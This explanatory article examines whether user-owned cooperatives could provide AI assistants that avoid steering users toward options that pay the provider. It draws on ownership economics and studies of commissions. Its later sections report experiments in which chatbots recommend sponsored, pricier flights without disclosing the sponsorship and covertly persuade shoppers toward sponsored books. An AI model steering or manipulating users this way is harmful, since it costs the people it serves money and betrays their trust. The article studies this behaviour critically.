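# User-Owned Cooperatives and AI Assistants That Serve Their Members

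## What user-owned cooperatives and AI assistants are

A user-owned cooperative is a firm whose customers own it and elect the people who run it. Credit unions, which take deposits from their members and lend to them, are the most familiar kind. An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language and, increasingly, makes bookings, buys things and writes to people on its user's behalf. Since about 2023, a small group of scholars and organisers has proposed that the people who rely on an assistant should own the organisation that provides it.

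Suppose a driver asks an AI assistant to find car insurance. Two policies offer identical cover, one for $600 a year and the other for $640. The more expensive insurer pays the assistant's provider $60 for every customer it gains this way, and the cheaper insurer pays nothing. If the assistant recommends the $640 policy, the provider earns $60, while the driver pays $40 more than necessary and has no easy way of finding out. Guiding a user towards a choice that pays the provider and serves the user less well is called steering.

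The figures are illustrative, but insurers already sell through AI assistants. OpenAI approved the first insurer's app inside ChatGPT, from the Spanish firm Tuio, in February 2026, and by June drivers in seven American states could get a Liberty Mutual quote there (Rosanes, 2026, *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers*). The French broker APRIL lets a customer go from conversation to purchase in one sitting. By December two American comparison sites, The Zebra and Insurify, had opened their marketplaces to consumers' own AI agents (PYMNTS, 2026, *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms*). The British site MoneySuperMarket was about to do something similar with OpenAI's personal agents (Visavadia, 2026, *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*).

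These launches open a sales channel but are no evidence that anyone has steered a driver. In the same year, though, advertising reached ChatGPT. OpenAI began a pilot in January and extended it to 31 European markets in August, and *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, notes that the ads appear most often when people ask what to buy. Models also seem to steer users when the operator, the organisation that sets up an assistant and writes its instructions, prompts them to. Wu and colleagues found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge, a result that *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) takes as its starting point. The law generally doesn't forbid this. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, points out that chatbots owe their users no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act loyally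 and carefully in another person's interest), so a chatbot could put an advertiser first without the user's knowledge.

### The working parts of a cooperative

The usual definition of a cooperative comes from the International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, the cooperative movement's common statement, which dates in its present form from 1995. It describes an association of people who join voluntarily to meet shared needs through "a jointly owned and democratically-controlled enterprise". The Alliance is revising the statement, but the June 2026 discussion draft, *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity*, begins its definition with the same words.

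Anyone who can use the service of a user-owned cooperative and is willing to accept the responsibilities of membership may join, according to MCCY's *Principles governing co-ops*, a Singapore government summary of the Alliance's principles. Joining usually means paying dues or buying a small share. Each member has one vote, regardless of how much money they put in or spend. Members elect a board, which hires the managers, and they may also vote directly on major policies.

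The last part is the surplus, the money left after the cooperative has paid its costs. The board can hold it in reserve, use it to lower prices, or return it as a patronage refund, a payment to members in proportion to how much they used the service. If the driver's assistant belonged to a cooperative, the insurer's $60 would go into this surplus, and no outside shareholder would have a claim on it. Which member ends up with the money is a separate and important question.

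Several other kinds of organisation resemble user-owned cooperatives. A worker cooperative has the same voting and board structure, but its employees hold the votes and board seats. COPAC's *The Guidelines concerning Statistics of Cooperatives*, which summarises the international standard for counting cooperatives, classifies them by their members' main interest, which in a worker cooperative is work. A worker-owned AI company would give its engineers a say over their employer, which may be good, but they would gain from the insurer's $60 much as shareholders do.

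The person using a cooperative's AI assistant may not have a vote in the cooperative. Sparreboom and Tinonin (2019) list corporations and nonprofit institutions, alongside individual clients, among the possible members of a consumer cooperative. In *An inference cooperative for academic AI*, Nathan Schneider proposes a cooperative whose members are universities, though students would write many of the prompts. After readers raised this point, he added that students should choose their own board representatives from the beginning.

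A nonprofit has no owners who can take the surplus, and its board commonly appoints its own successors, so using its service doesn't give a person a vote. A cooperative can also be a nonprofit. Schneider expects his university cooperative to be a nonprofit that provides its services at cost.

Mutuals are the organizations most similar to user-owned cooperatives. A mutual insurer's policyholders own it, but they normally become owners when they take out a policy and stop being owners when it ends, without buying a separate share. Because customers own both kinds of organization, the long record of mutual insurers is relevant evidence about AI cooperatives.

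In a trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries under a fiduciary duty. The beneficiaries ordinarily don't elect the trustees, but they can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Data trusts apply this arrangement to personal data. Erickson would impose the fiduciary duty on AI companies without changing who owns them. For instance, a provider that had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked about small-business loans. This is probably the main alternative to the cooperative proposal, and it has the advantage that nobody has to found a new company.

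### The layers of an assistant

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. The user sees a single product, but Schneider prefers to describe it as a stack of layers that different organisations can control. This matters in the insurance case because each layer offers a different way to bias the choice.

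| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it | How it could tilt the insurance choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Generates the answers and decisions, according to parameters fixed in training | The developer; with an open-weight model (one that anyone may download), also whoever retrains a copy | Training has rewarded agreeable answers over correct ones |
| Inference | Runs the trained model on servers to produce each answer | The developer or a separate hosting company | The host keeps the driver's questions and sells what they reveal |
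| Standing instructions | Text that the model receives before the user's first message | The operator | The text tells the model to mention "partner" insurers first |
| Tools and permissions | Connect the model to quote services, browsers and payments, and limit what it may do without asking | The operator picks the tools, outside firms run many of them, and the user grants permissions | Only paying insurers' quotes ever reach the model |
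| Stored user data | Holds past conversations, documents and preferences | The operator | Old chats show that the driver never compares prices |

One company controls most layers of a big commercial assistant. A cooperative would more likely control the instructions, the choice of tools and the stored data, and use another organization's model and servers. Controlling the instructions and tools costs little and would help the cooperative prevent the two crudest methods of steering, which are biased instructions and a biased set of tools.

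It does leave gaps, though. A hosting company may be able to read what members write. The Inference Cooperative's *Models*, a catalogue from one of the first AI cooperatives, distinguishes hosts whose sealed hardware prevents this from hosts that only promise not to keep or misuse the data. A cooperative can also inherit faults from a model it downloads, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, observes that sycophancy arises wherever developers train models on human ratings, whatever their revenue model.

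### Three meanings of "aligned with members"

People who say that a cooperative's assistant would be "aligned with its members" can mean three different things, and cooperative ownership matters much more for some of these meanings than for others.

The phrase can mean that the provider's incentives match its users' interests. Lange's paper explains most clearly why this differs from good behaviour by the assistant. A developer that corrects a bad output may still have the commercial interest that produced it, and would then make its next decision under the same conflict. Lange compares this to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture that profits her personally, which breaches her duty even if the venture does well. On his account, fiduciary law requires eliminating such a conflict if possible, neutralising it if not, and stopping the activity if neither can be done. The measures he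 recommends to AI companies, such as separating the engagement team from the design team and bringing in independent reviewers, are all ways to neutralise the conflict.

Cooperative ownership is an attempt at the first step, though Lange does not frame it that way. If the more expensive policy in the example cost $700, an investor-owned provider would still gain $60 by recommending it. A cooperative's members would be giving up $100 to collect $60, so a board that answers to them would have no reason to want that. This is central to the economic argument for user ownership, and it is the only one of the three meanings that ownership addresses directly. Even here, the benefit depends on managers doing what the owners would want. Owners who are also customers can still face agency costs, the losses owners suffer when managers pursue their own ends.

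A second meaning, the most common among AI researchers, is that the model does what its operator intends. This is independent of the first meaning. The models that recommended the overpriced flight were doing roughly what their operator's instructions suggested, so following those instructions more closely would have made things worse for the traveller. A cooperative with excellent intentions can also run a model that misreads the exclusions in an insurance policy. Schneider concedes this in his university proposal, where he lists factual errors, sycophancy and harm to mental health among the known problems and accepts that nobody can guarantee the guardrails will work. Members can vote to switch models, but voting can't make a model reliable.

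An assistant can benefit the membership as a whole while harming the member who is using it. In the example of the $640 policy, the driver loses $40 and the cooperative collects $60, so the members together are $20 ahead. If the cooperative has 10,000 members and uses the money to cut everyone's dues, each member gains 0.6 cents, while the driver alone bears the $40 loss. A majority could vote for this arrangement without any manager behaving badly. Refunding the $60 to the driver whose purchase generated it would leave the driver $20 better off, but a refund based on how much each member uses the assistant would not. A refund tied to the sale or a ban on commissions would therefore protect the driver, but one-member-one-vote does not guarantee either.

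Little academic work addresses this. Lange treats fiduciary duties as owed to particular people and leaves conflicts between users for later work. Gabriel and colleagues find the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" inadequate when helping one person harms another. They list eight ways an assistant can go wrong in its dealings with its user, its developer and society. One is favouring the developer at the user's expense, which cooperatives are meant to prevent. Another is favouring the user at society's expense, which a firm that answers only to its users has, if anything, less reason to avoid.

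### The proposal and its advocates

People wanted assistants that answer to their users before the current technology existed. When Richard Whitt, then a fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, wrote about Alexa and Siri, he wanted a personal AI that would deal with the companies' assistants on its owner's behalf, but he did not say who would provide it or pay for it. Cooperatives are one answer to those questions. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Cooperatives Should Embrace the Opportunities of AI* described an early version, in which members pool their data and co-own the models trained on it.

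The best-known advocate is Trebor Scholz of the same consortium. Its November 2026 conference in Bangkok was expected to draw more than 160 participants from 40 countries, according to Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI* (2026). In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scholz and Mark Esposito claim that ethical guidelines cannot override the incentives that ownership creates, and that workers, communities and public institutions must therefore take over AI's infrastructure layer by layer, down to the minerals. They call the result a "solidarity stack" and admit that the cooperative computing projects they cite are experimental and small.

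Schneider (2026), a media scholar at the University of Colorado, argues in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den* that inference, or running a trained model, suits a cooperative because its cost rises with use and it needs no large upfront investment. He has since founded the Inference Cooperative, whose members can adopt binding policies and dismiss him as manager.

The two positions conflict more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Scholz and Esposito write that a democratic AI cannot simply rent space on the existing stack. Schneider's university plan begins by renting servers from a commercial cloud company, and his own cooperative relies on Chinese open-weight models. Schneider seems to be right on the narrow question of steering, since a cooperative can write honest instructions and choose honest tools without owning a mine or a data centre. Scholz and Esposito have the stronger argument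 about dependence, because a cooperative that rents everything expensive can only offer what its suppliers are willing to supply.

Whether any of this would help the driver depends first on whether customers who own their provider get a better deal. AI cooperatives are too new to settle that question, but credit unions and mutual insurers are old enough, having competed for generations with investor-owned firms that sell much the same products.

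The other uncertainty is whether a user-owned cooperative can provide AI agents. It would have to pay for computing power without selling shares to investors, and enough members would have to vote, with enough understanding, to give the board a reason to listen to them. Someone would also have to answer for what the agents do. Schneider worries that a cooperative would take on liability that universities now leave to their suppliers. If a member's agent bought the wrong insurance policy and the member sued, the damages would come out of a surplus that belongs partly to that member and partly to thousands of others who had no part in the purchase.

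## The theory of when users should own a firm

Investors, workers, suppliers or customers could own a firm, and investors own most large companies. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar at Yale, gave the best-known explanation of why, and of when customers should own the firm instead. He developed the idea for insurers in a 1985 paper and extended it to all kinds of firms in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) is a shorter restatement.

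He calls the members of all these groups the firm's patrons. The owners are the patrons who have both the right to control the firm, usually by electing its board, and the right to its net earnings. On this view, a company with shareholders is also a cooperative, one whose members supply capital.

### Two costs in one sum

Dealing with a firm as an outsider can be expensive. The firm may know more than its customer, or have no rivals, or wait until the customer can't easily leave and then raise the price. If the customers own the firm, its owners gain nothing by treating customers this way. But owning a firm also costs something, because the owners have to watch the managers, settle their disagreements and absorb losses. Hansmann concludes that the best owners are the group that makes the total of these costs lowest:

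total cost if group *j* owns the firm = O(*j*) + C(1, *j*) + C(2, *j*) + … + C(*n*, *j*)

O(*j*) is the cost of ownership when group *j* owns the firm. C(1, *j*) is group 1's cost of dealing with the firm through ordinary contracts when group *j* owns it, and so on through all *n* groups of patrons. The sum covers every group because a change of owner affects them all. For example, lenders may charge more if a firm has no shareholders to take the first losses.

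Here are some invented figures for an AI assistant, in dollars per user per year:

| Cost | Investors own it | Users own it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the firm (watching managers, deciding together, bearing risk) | 10 | 25 |
| Users' dealings with the firm | 40 | 5 |
| Lenders' and investors' dealings with the firm | 0 | 15 |
| Employees' dealings with the firm | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 50 |

On these figures, users should own the provider, but by a small margin. If easy switching or a good regulator cut users' costs under investor ownership from $40 to $20, the total cost of investor ownership would fall to $35, and user ownership would cost $15 more per person per year.

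Hansmann gives several reasons why the cost of dealing with a firm can be high. One is market power, which is why customers in much of the American West own the cooperatives that distribute their electricity. Another is lock-in. Bank of America created the Visa card and licensed it to other banks, but many held back because they feared what Bank of America could do to them once they had invested in the system. It eventually sold Visa to the banks that used it. Long contracts also create risks. A life insurance policy can run for decades, and inflation may turn it into a bad bargain for either side, but policyholders who own the insurer gain as owners what they lose as customers. In a review of *The Ownership of Enterprise*, Orts finds two further costs in the book: conflicts among patrons and the unpleasantness of purely adversarial dealing.

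Some owners monitor managers better than others. Farmers monitor their supply cooperatives well because they know the business, deal with it constantly and depend on it for their income. Someone who pays a small monthly subscription for an assistant has much less reason to read its accounts. Shareholders also have a check on managers that members lack, because a buyer who thinks the managers are wasting money can buy up the shares and replace them. Laux and Muermann (2006), in *Mutual versus Stock Insurers*, credit this point to Mayers and Smith, who argued that mutual insurers remove the conflict between owners and customers but have a worse one between owners and managers.

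Hansmann thinks that the costs of deciding together often matter more than monitoring or risk. Employees are very well placed to watch their managers, yet they rarely own large firms. In nearly all firms with many owners, the owners' interests are almost identical. A farmers' marketing cooperative typically handles a single crop, although handling several would spread its risks. Leading law firms once commonly divided profits among partners strictly by age, which removed any financial reward for productivity but avoided arguments over how to divide them.

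### Quality that buyers cannot see

When fertiliser and hybrid seed first came on the market in the early twentieth century, farmers couldn't check their quality. According to Hansmann, investor-owned producers exploited this, so farmers set up cooperatives to make and sell the products themselves. Investor-owned firms won the trade back only once buyers could check quality, partly because of federal disclosure rules. Life insurance began in a similar way, because an insurer that collects premiums for decades can gamble with them or pay them out as dividends. Before American states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-nineteenth century, only mutuals managed to sell whole-life policies.

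User ownership removes the profit from hiding bad quality, but it doesn't make quality easier to see. It can therefore become unnecessary when buyers have another way to judge quality. Farmers, for example, had less need to own fertiliser factories once the bags carried reliable labels.

Sometimes buyers are too scattered or transient to act as owners. Hansmann's solution is a nonprofit, whose managers can't pay themselves its earnings and so have less to gain by cheating. A donor to Oxfam cannot check whether her money fed anyone, and a nursing home resident may be unable to object to sedation that makes him cheaper to look after. The drawback is that managers must be motivated by pride and professionalism instead of profit. A nonprofit can also survive indefinitely while earning no return on its capital, so its survival is little evidence that it works well. Herbst and Prüfer (2016) formalise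 the choice between profit-making firms, nonprofits and cooperatives. In models of this kind, profit-making firms usually supply the lowest quality and nonprofits the highest, while a cooperative does best overall if its members can make decisions easily.

Expert advice is an extreme case, because the buyer may be unable to judge it even afterwards. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports experiments on such markets with people and language models. Each consumer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and earns 10 if an expert solves it. The expert can see which problem it is. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. A selfish expert who faces no liability will always use the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Consumers who foresee this expect to earn only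 5 before paying. They can earn 1.6 by staying out of the market, so they will pay at most 3, since prices are whole numbers. The market then produces an average gain of 3 per consumer, compared with 6 under honest treatment.

Human experts did better than this prediction because many of them were more honest than the theory assumes and consumers trusted them. When language models played both sides without a liability rule, they completed no successful deals, since the model experts set aggressive prices and consistently intended to cheat. But the best results came when human experts could delegate to a model, choose its objective and show it to consumers. Models with a stated concern for others then displaced the selfish ones. When experts could hide the objective, the gains disappeared.

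Erlei's result is a problem for the cooperative proposal, because it suggests that a truthful statement of an assistant's objectives could replace ownership, much as the label on the fertiliser bag did. However, consumers in the experiment could rely on the statement. An AI company can publish good objectives and still take commissions, so someone would have to check that it follows them. Each experiment also lasted only one round, so concern for reputation could not influence anyone's behaviour.

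### Hart and Moore on voting

Hansmann's sum includes the cost of deciding together, but not the reasons group decisions go wrong. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. outside ownership*, model these formally. They compare a nonprofit cooperative, in which consumers have one vote each, with a firm in which an outsider has all the control and takes all the profit. In the model, people keep their true preferences private, so they cannot bargain their way out of a bad decision later.

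An outside owner with some market power tailors decisions to the marginal customer, the one about to leave or join. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 users would stay whatever happens and 10 are undecided. If the 90 want better privacy and the 10 want a livelier voice, the owner has reason to pay for the voice. If the users owned the firm and ranked the options the same way, they would vote unanimously for the best one.

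When members value a proposal differently, a majority may vote down something worth more than it costs. Suppose a privacy upgrade would cost each of five members $3, and three of them value it at $2 and the other two at $9. The vote goes three to two against, although the upgrade is worth $24 in total and costs $15. A majority vote follows the median member, who values the upgrade at $2, while the average value is $4.80. Software makes it easy to offer such upgrades as optional extras, so the two members who want this one could buy it for themselves. The problem is harder to avoid for decisions that bind every member, such as which company hosts the members' data.

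Hart and Moore show that under perfect competition an outside owner does as well as any owner could, because customers who get a bad deal leave. A cooperative typically falls short. If it has a cost advantage over the market, it uses that advantage to shield its members from competitive pressure, and the median member may still be unrepresentative. Their earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), applies the argument to trading exchanges and concludes that a cooperative becomes less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition grows and as its members' interests become more skewed.

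Stock exchanges seem to show that competition can lead cooperatives to convert to investor ownership. Brokers traditionally owned the exchanges, but as new technology brought in rival trading venues, exchanges began to convert. *Changes in the Ownership and Governance of Securities Exchanges* (Steil, 2002) cites surveys in which a large majority of the world's exchanges wanted to do so. Cooperatives also convert for other reasons. Hansmann notes that MasterCard, which banks had owned jointly, went public in 2006 under the threat of antitrust action.

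### A commission of 6 and a commission of 10

Both theories apply to steering. Suppose an assistant can recommend product A, which is worth 100 to the buyer net of its price, or product B, which is worth 92. The buyer can't tell them apart and follows the recommendation. Only B's seller pays a commission.

| Provider | Commission of 6 | Commission of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | Recommends B. The provider gains 6 and the buyer loses 8 | Recommends B. The provider gains 10 and the buyer loses 8 |
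| Cooperative that pools commissions | Recommends A, since B would cost the members 2 overall | Recommends B. The members gain 2 overall, but the buyer loses 8 |
| Cooperative that refunds the commission to the buyer | Recommends A, since B with the refund is worth 98 | Recommends B, which with the refund is worth 102 |
| Any provider under a ban on commissions | Recommends A | Recommends A |

An investor-owned provider that doesn't fear losing the buyer gains from steering her at any commission above zero. A cooperative that pools commissions gains only when the commission exceeds the buyer's loss of 8, so user ownership doesn't remove the incentive to steer at larger commissions. A refund or a ban would protect the buyer, as either would have protected the driver in the insurance example, but at a commission of 10 a refund would leave her 2 better off than a ban.

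Pooling is harmless if the members are alike. If 100 members each buy once at a commission of 10, each loses 8 and receives 10 from the pool, a net gain of 2. If only a few buy, those few bear the loss, as the driver did.

A vote can turn out even worse than in the table. Suppose that only 10 of the 100 members buy. At a commission of 6, the pool holds 60 and pays each member 0.6. Each buyer loses 7.4 after receiving that share, while the other 90 members gain 0.6 each. The members lose 20 in total, but a self-interested majority would still vote to steer. This is again Hart and Moore's problem of an unrepresentative median voter. The problem matters less if the assistant handles many kinds of purchase, because most members will then be the buyer some of the time.

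The managers' interests may also differ from the members'. Laux and Muermann assume that an insurer's manager can keep a fraction of the firm's surplus, in perks or pet projects, whoever owns the firm. If the manager of a cooperative could keep a tenth of its surplus, a commission of 6 would be worth 0.6 to him, even though it cost the members 2.

In *How (not) to pay for advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2011) model how banning commissions affects customers who are either wary of commissions or naive about them. Naive customers pay nothing for the advice and too much for the product, so a cap or a ban helps them. But an adviser who earns the same whatever the customer buys has little reason to find out whether an unusual product would suit her, and a commission on that product gives him one. If customers are wary, a ban can therefore make the advice worse. Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition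 through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011) adds that commissions make advisers respond to conditions on the sellers' side. In the example, B's seller may be able to pay 10 because B is much cheaper to make. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* reports an important exception, which is that mandatory disclosure is good policy if an adviser's future reputation doesn't matter.

The effect of biased advice on buyers also depends on how the favoured seller uses its advantage. In de Cornière and Taylor's (2019) *A model of biased intermediation*, the favoured seller has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival when sellers' and buyers' interests align, and buyers can be better off than with neutral advice. When those interests conflict, the favoured seller offers a worse deal than its rival.

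The argument that commissions motivate advisers is probably weaker for an assistant than for a human broker. A human needs an hour to compare one more insurance policy, while an assistant needs some computing time, which a cooperative could pay for out of members' dues.

### The case that competition is enough

So far the investor-owned provider could steer the buyer without risk of losing her, but in reality she may notice and leave. If the chance of that is *p* and her future business is worth *L* to the provider, steering is profitable only when the commission is greater than *p* × *L*. With *L* at 100 and a commission of 6, steering is profitable only if the chance of losing her is below 6%. If buyers notice bad advice and can leave easily, the investor-owned provider gives good advice out of self-interest, and buyers don't have to spend time governing a cooperative.

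Competition may give users good advice even when every provider is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults medical AI systems, each built by a drug company that prefers its own drug. No system is trustworthy, but the companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their interests matches the doctor's. In one version of the model, she tests all the systems and then picks the best. Suppose she ended up with worse advice than a perfectly loyal system would give. Any company could get her to choose its system by offering the loyal one, so if none does, each must prefer the current outcome. But they can't all prefer an outcome that is worse for her if their interests average out to hers. She must therefore get advice about as good as the loyal system's.

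The argument depends largely on this condition. If A's seller sponsors one assistant and B's seller sponsors another, the biases cancel. If only B's seller pays, every assistant favours B, and averaging them doesn't remove the bias. Collina and colleagues also tested their assumption on data, for instance by rewording one prompt a hundred ways to simulate a hundred imperfect attempts to copy a person's moral judgements. A weighted mixture came much closer to the target than any single attempt did. But those attempts all aimed to copy the person faithfully and erred in different directions, whereas commissions can push every provider the same way. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, expect sellers to stop paying search engines and shopping sites for exposure and pay the companies behind AI agents directly, which would give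 all of those companies a similar incentive to favour paying sellers.

Competition can also serve users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), by four of the same five researchers, extends the model to many such users. If providers can tailor an assistant to each person, they compete for each person separately, and under a condition like the earlier one, everybody gets advice nearly as good as a loyal assistant could give from the information that all the providers share. If each provider must offer everyone the same assistant, the market can settle into an equilibrium where the assistants reveal nothing useful. A competitive market with tailored assistants doesn't need a common policy that most users can accept, as a cooperative does.

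User ownership also has drawbacks. Abrardi, Colombo and Mori accept that consumer-owners have better aims than investors, since they count the benefit to customers as well as profit. But consumers usually differ from one another more than investors do, which makes collective decisions harder. The philosopher Joseph Heath goes further in *Are cooperatives more virtuous than corporations?*, arguing that cooperatives are good for their owners just as corporations are good for theirs, with few extra benefits for anyone else. The pooled commission of 10 fits his description well, because the members gain 2 at the expense of a seller who loses money and a buyer who makes a bad purchase.

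Hansmann's theory gives the sceptics another argument. He reasons that where firms can change owners easily, the forms of ownership that survive should be roughly the efficient ones, and investors own nearly every widely used assistant. This evidence is weaker because the industry is young, and much of the investor ownership may be due to the need for capital to pay for computing, which is a separate problem for cooperatives.

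### Testing both sides on AI assistants

Users can see some of an assistant's quality, such as whether code runs or a booking goes through. Steering is harder to notice because the user sees only the recommendation she got. In the example, she would have to find out about A's extra 8 on her own. People are also slow to suspect a conflict of interest. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of six thousand Europeans who had recently bought financial products, in which more than half believed their adviser's advice was completely independent. They find that competition protects naive customers to some extent, but firms have little incentive to educate them.

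On the other hand, a driver today can check an assistant's advice more quickly than a farmer in 1910 could test a bag of fertiliser, by putting the same question to three assistants. Researchers can also send one assistant the same question thousands of times and vary only the commission. Such audits are the closest equivalent to a label on the fertiliser bag, but they get harder when the assistant tailors its answers to each user, because a test account has no history.

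Switching assistants is easy in the first week and harder after a year. By then the assistant may know the user's medical history, her tastes and her employer's expense rules, and she has set up routines and given it access to her accounts. She could move the documents fairly easily, but she would have to rebuild most of the rest. This undermines the result about tailored assistants, because the stored knowledge that lets providers compete for each user also makes her harder to win away. Collina and colleagues assume that users compare all the assistants and choose freely, which describes new users better than established ones.

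User ownership removes the owners' reason to exploit this kind of lock-in, though the lock-in itself remains. It does less about lock-in to outside platforms. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user who has built automated routines around a platform such as a shop or a booking site. If the platform may refuse access to her agent, she loses the value of those routines when the two sides fall out. A legal right to delegate lets her keep part of it. Lin and colleagues expect big platforms to resist outside agents, and a cooperative's agent would face the same resistance. A right to delegate and a right to take her data to a competitor would each help every user, whoever owned her assistant, but they would also weaken the case for user ownership by making it easier to leave a provider.

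Members of an AI cooperative will probably have more varied interests than growers of a single crop. A programmer may run an assistant all day and a pensioner may use it twice a week, so they will disagree about whether to charge by use. Members will also disagree about which model to use, how cautious it should be and what it should say about politics. They have more in common on steering, since each of them would want an honest recommendation when buying something. This suggests a cooperative with a narrow membership, such as one profession or a group of universities, or one that protects a few rules, such as the refund, from change by an ordinary majority vote and leaves the rest to personal settings.

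If members rarely vote, as is common in large cooperatives, the firm becomes something like a nonprofit whose board chooses itself. It still has no shareholders to collect the commission, so some of the benefit of user ownership would survive. But the managers would be harder to monitor, and a legal duty of loyalty might then protect users at least as well as a vote.

Theory doesn't determine whether users lose 40 or 20 when investors own their assistant. That depends on how often paid assistants steer users, how large the commissions are compared with the harm, and how many users notice. Experiments can measure the steering but not the cost of user ownership, for which the table uses a guess of $25 a year. The accounts of credit unions and mutual insurers are better evidence of that cost, because these firms have been paying it for generations.

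## Experiments on whose interests AI assistants serve

The most direct way to measure steering is to give a model a sponsor and record what it recommends. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, did this with a flight-booking assistant. Its standing instructions named a few airlines that paid the company a commission, and suggested but did not require giving their flights priority. A customer then asked for a flight on a fixed route and date, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that brand bias would cancel out.

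Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the exact rates have probably changed. But *Just Ask for a Table* repeats the test on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, and finds a similar result. It estimates how strongly a model favours the sponsor by default at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.86 in the original.

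That default comes from a formula that Wu and colleagues fitted after varying the commission and the customer's wealth:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap price − sponsored price) ÷ customer's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets effects be added together. Here α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor when money plays no part, β is the weight it gives to the customer's cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models had a large α. Most also recommended the expensive flight less often when it would take a bigger share of the customer's wealth. The models responded much less consistently to the commission, which ranged from 1% to 20% of the ticket price, though some already recommended the sponsor so often that they had little room to do so more.

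Unlike the cooperative in the commission example, the models did not reliably weigh the commission against the buyer's loss. They mostly followed hints from whoever wrote the instructions, regardless of what the hints were worth. This leaves the decision about steering to the operator, and an honest board could prevent much of the steering by leaving the hint out.

The models also gave the sponsored recommendation more often to customers whose jobs suggested that they were well off (64% of the time) than to poorer customers (49%). Letting the models reason before answering widened the gap. An auditor who posed only as a poor customer would therefore have underestimated the problem.

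In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that paid no commission and wanted to book. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in about 88% of trials. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers, but the models didn't mention the sponsorship in 65% of these cases on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least inclined to recommend the sponsor, left it out in 98%. When the sponsor was a predatory lender, GPT-5.1 recommended it 71% of the time, which makes Erickson's example of an assistant sponsored by payday lenders look less hypothetical.

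### Shoppers who didn't notice

The customers in those trials were simulated. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 real people who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways.

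| How the sponsored books were promoted | Shoppers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

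Chance alone would give about 20% in the middle column. The last column shows what share of the books a shopper named as promoted were actually promoted. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero.

Putting sponsored books first in a chat did little more than putting them first on a search page. The increase came from the chatbot's persuasion, which worked about equally well for all five models. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book was 61.2% without labels and 55.5% with them. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, which weakens the case that disclosure protects buyers. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the label on the book but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments.

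The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, but the tactics most closely associated with a sale were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A rule against false advertising would not cover most of this. A shopper would miss most of it too, because she sees only one conversation and has no neutral description for comparison.

The shoppers probably did not lose much. After choosing a book, each could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people who had talked to a persuading chatbot and by about one point among those who had used search. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites the dollar test as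 a limit on what the experiment can show about harm.

The design also made serious losses unlikely. The chatbot's catalogue tool returned the five best matches for a request and marked one as sponsored, so the sponsored book usually suited the reader about as well as the others. The $640 insurance policy, by contrast, is defined as worse for the driver. Wu and colleagues tested a worse deal on simulated customers, while Salvi and colleagues tested a deal that was about as good on real people. An experiment that offered real buyers a worse deal would be closer to the driver's case than either study.

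The results weaken the argument that competition will discipline a provider that steers its customers, since that depends on customers noticing and leaving. Only 22% of people reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded them openly, and 15% did when it hid its intent. People who used the chatbots also rated the experience more highly than people who used search. However, a single shopping session gave people little time to grow suspicious.

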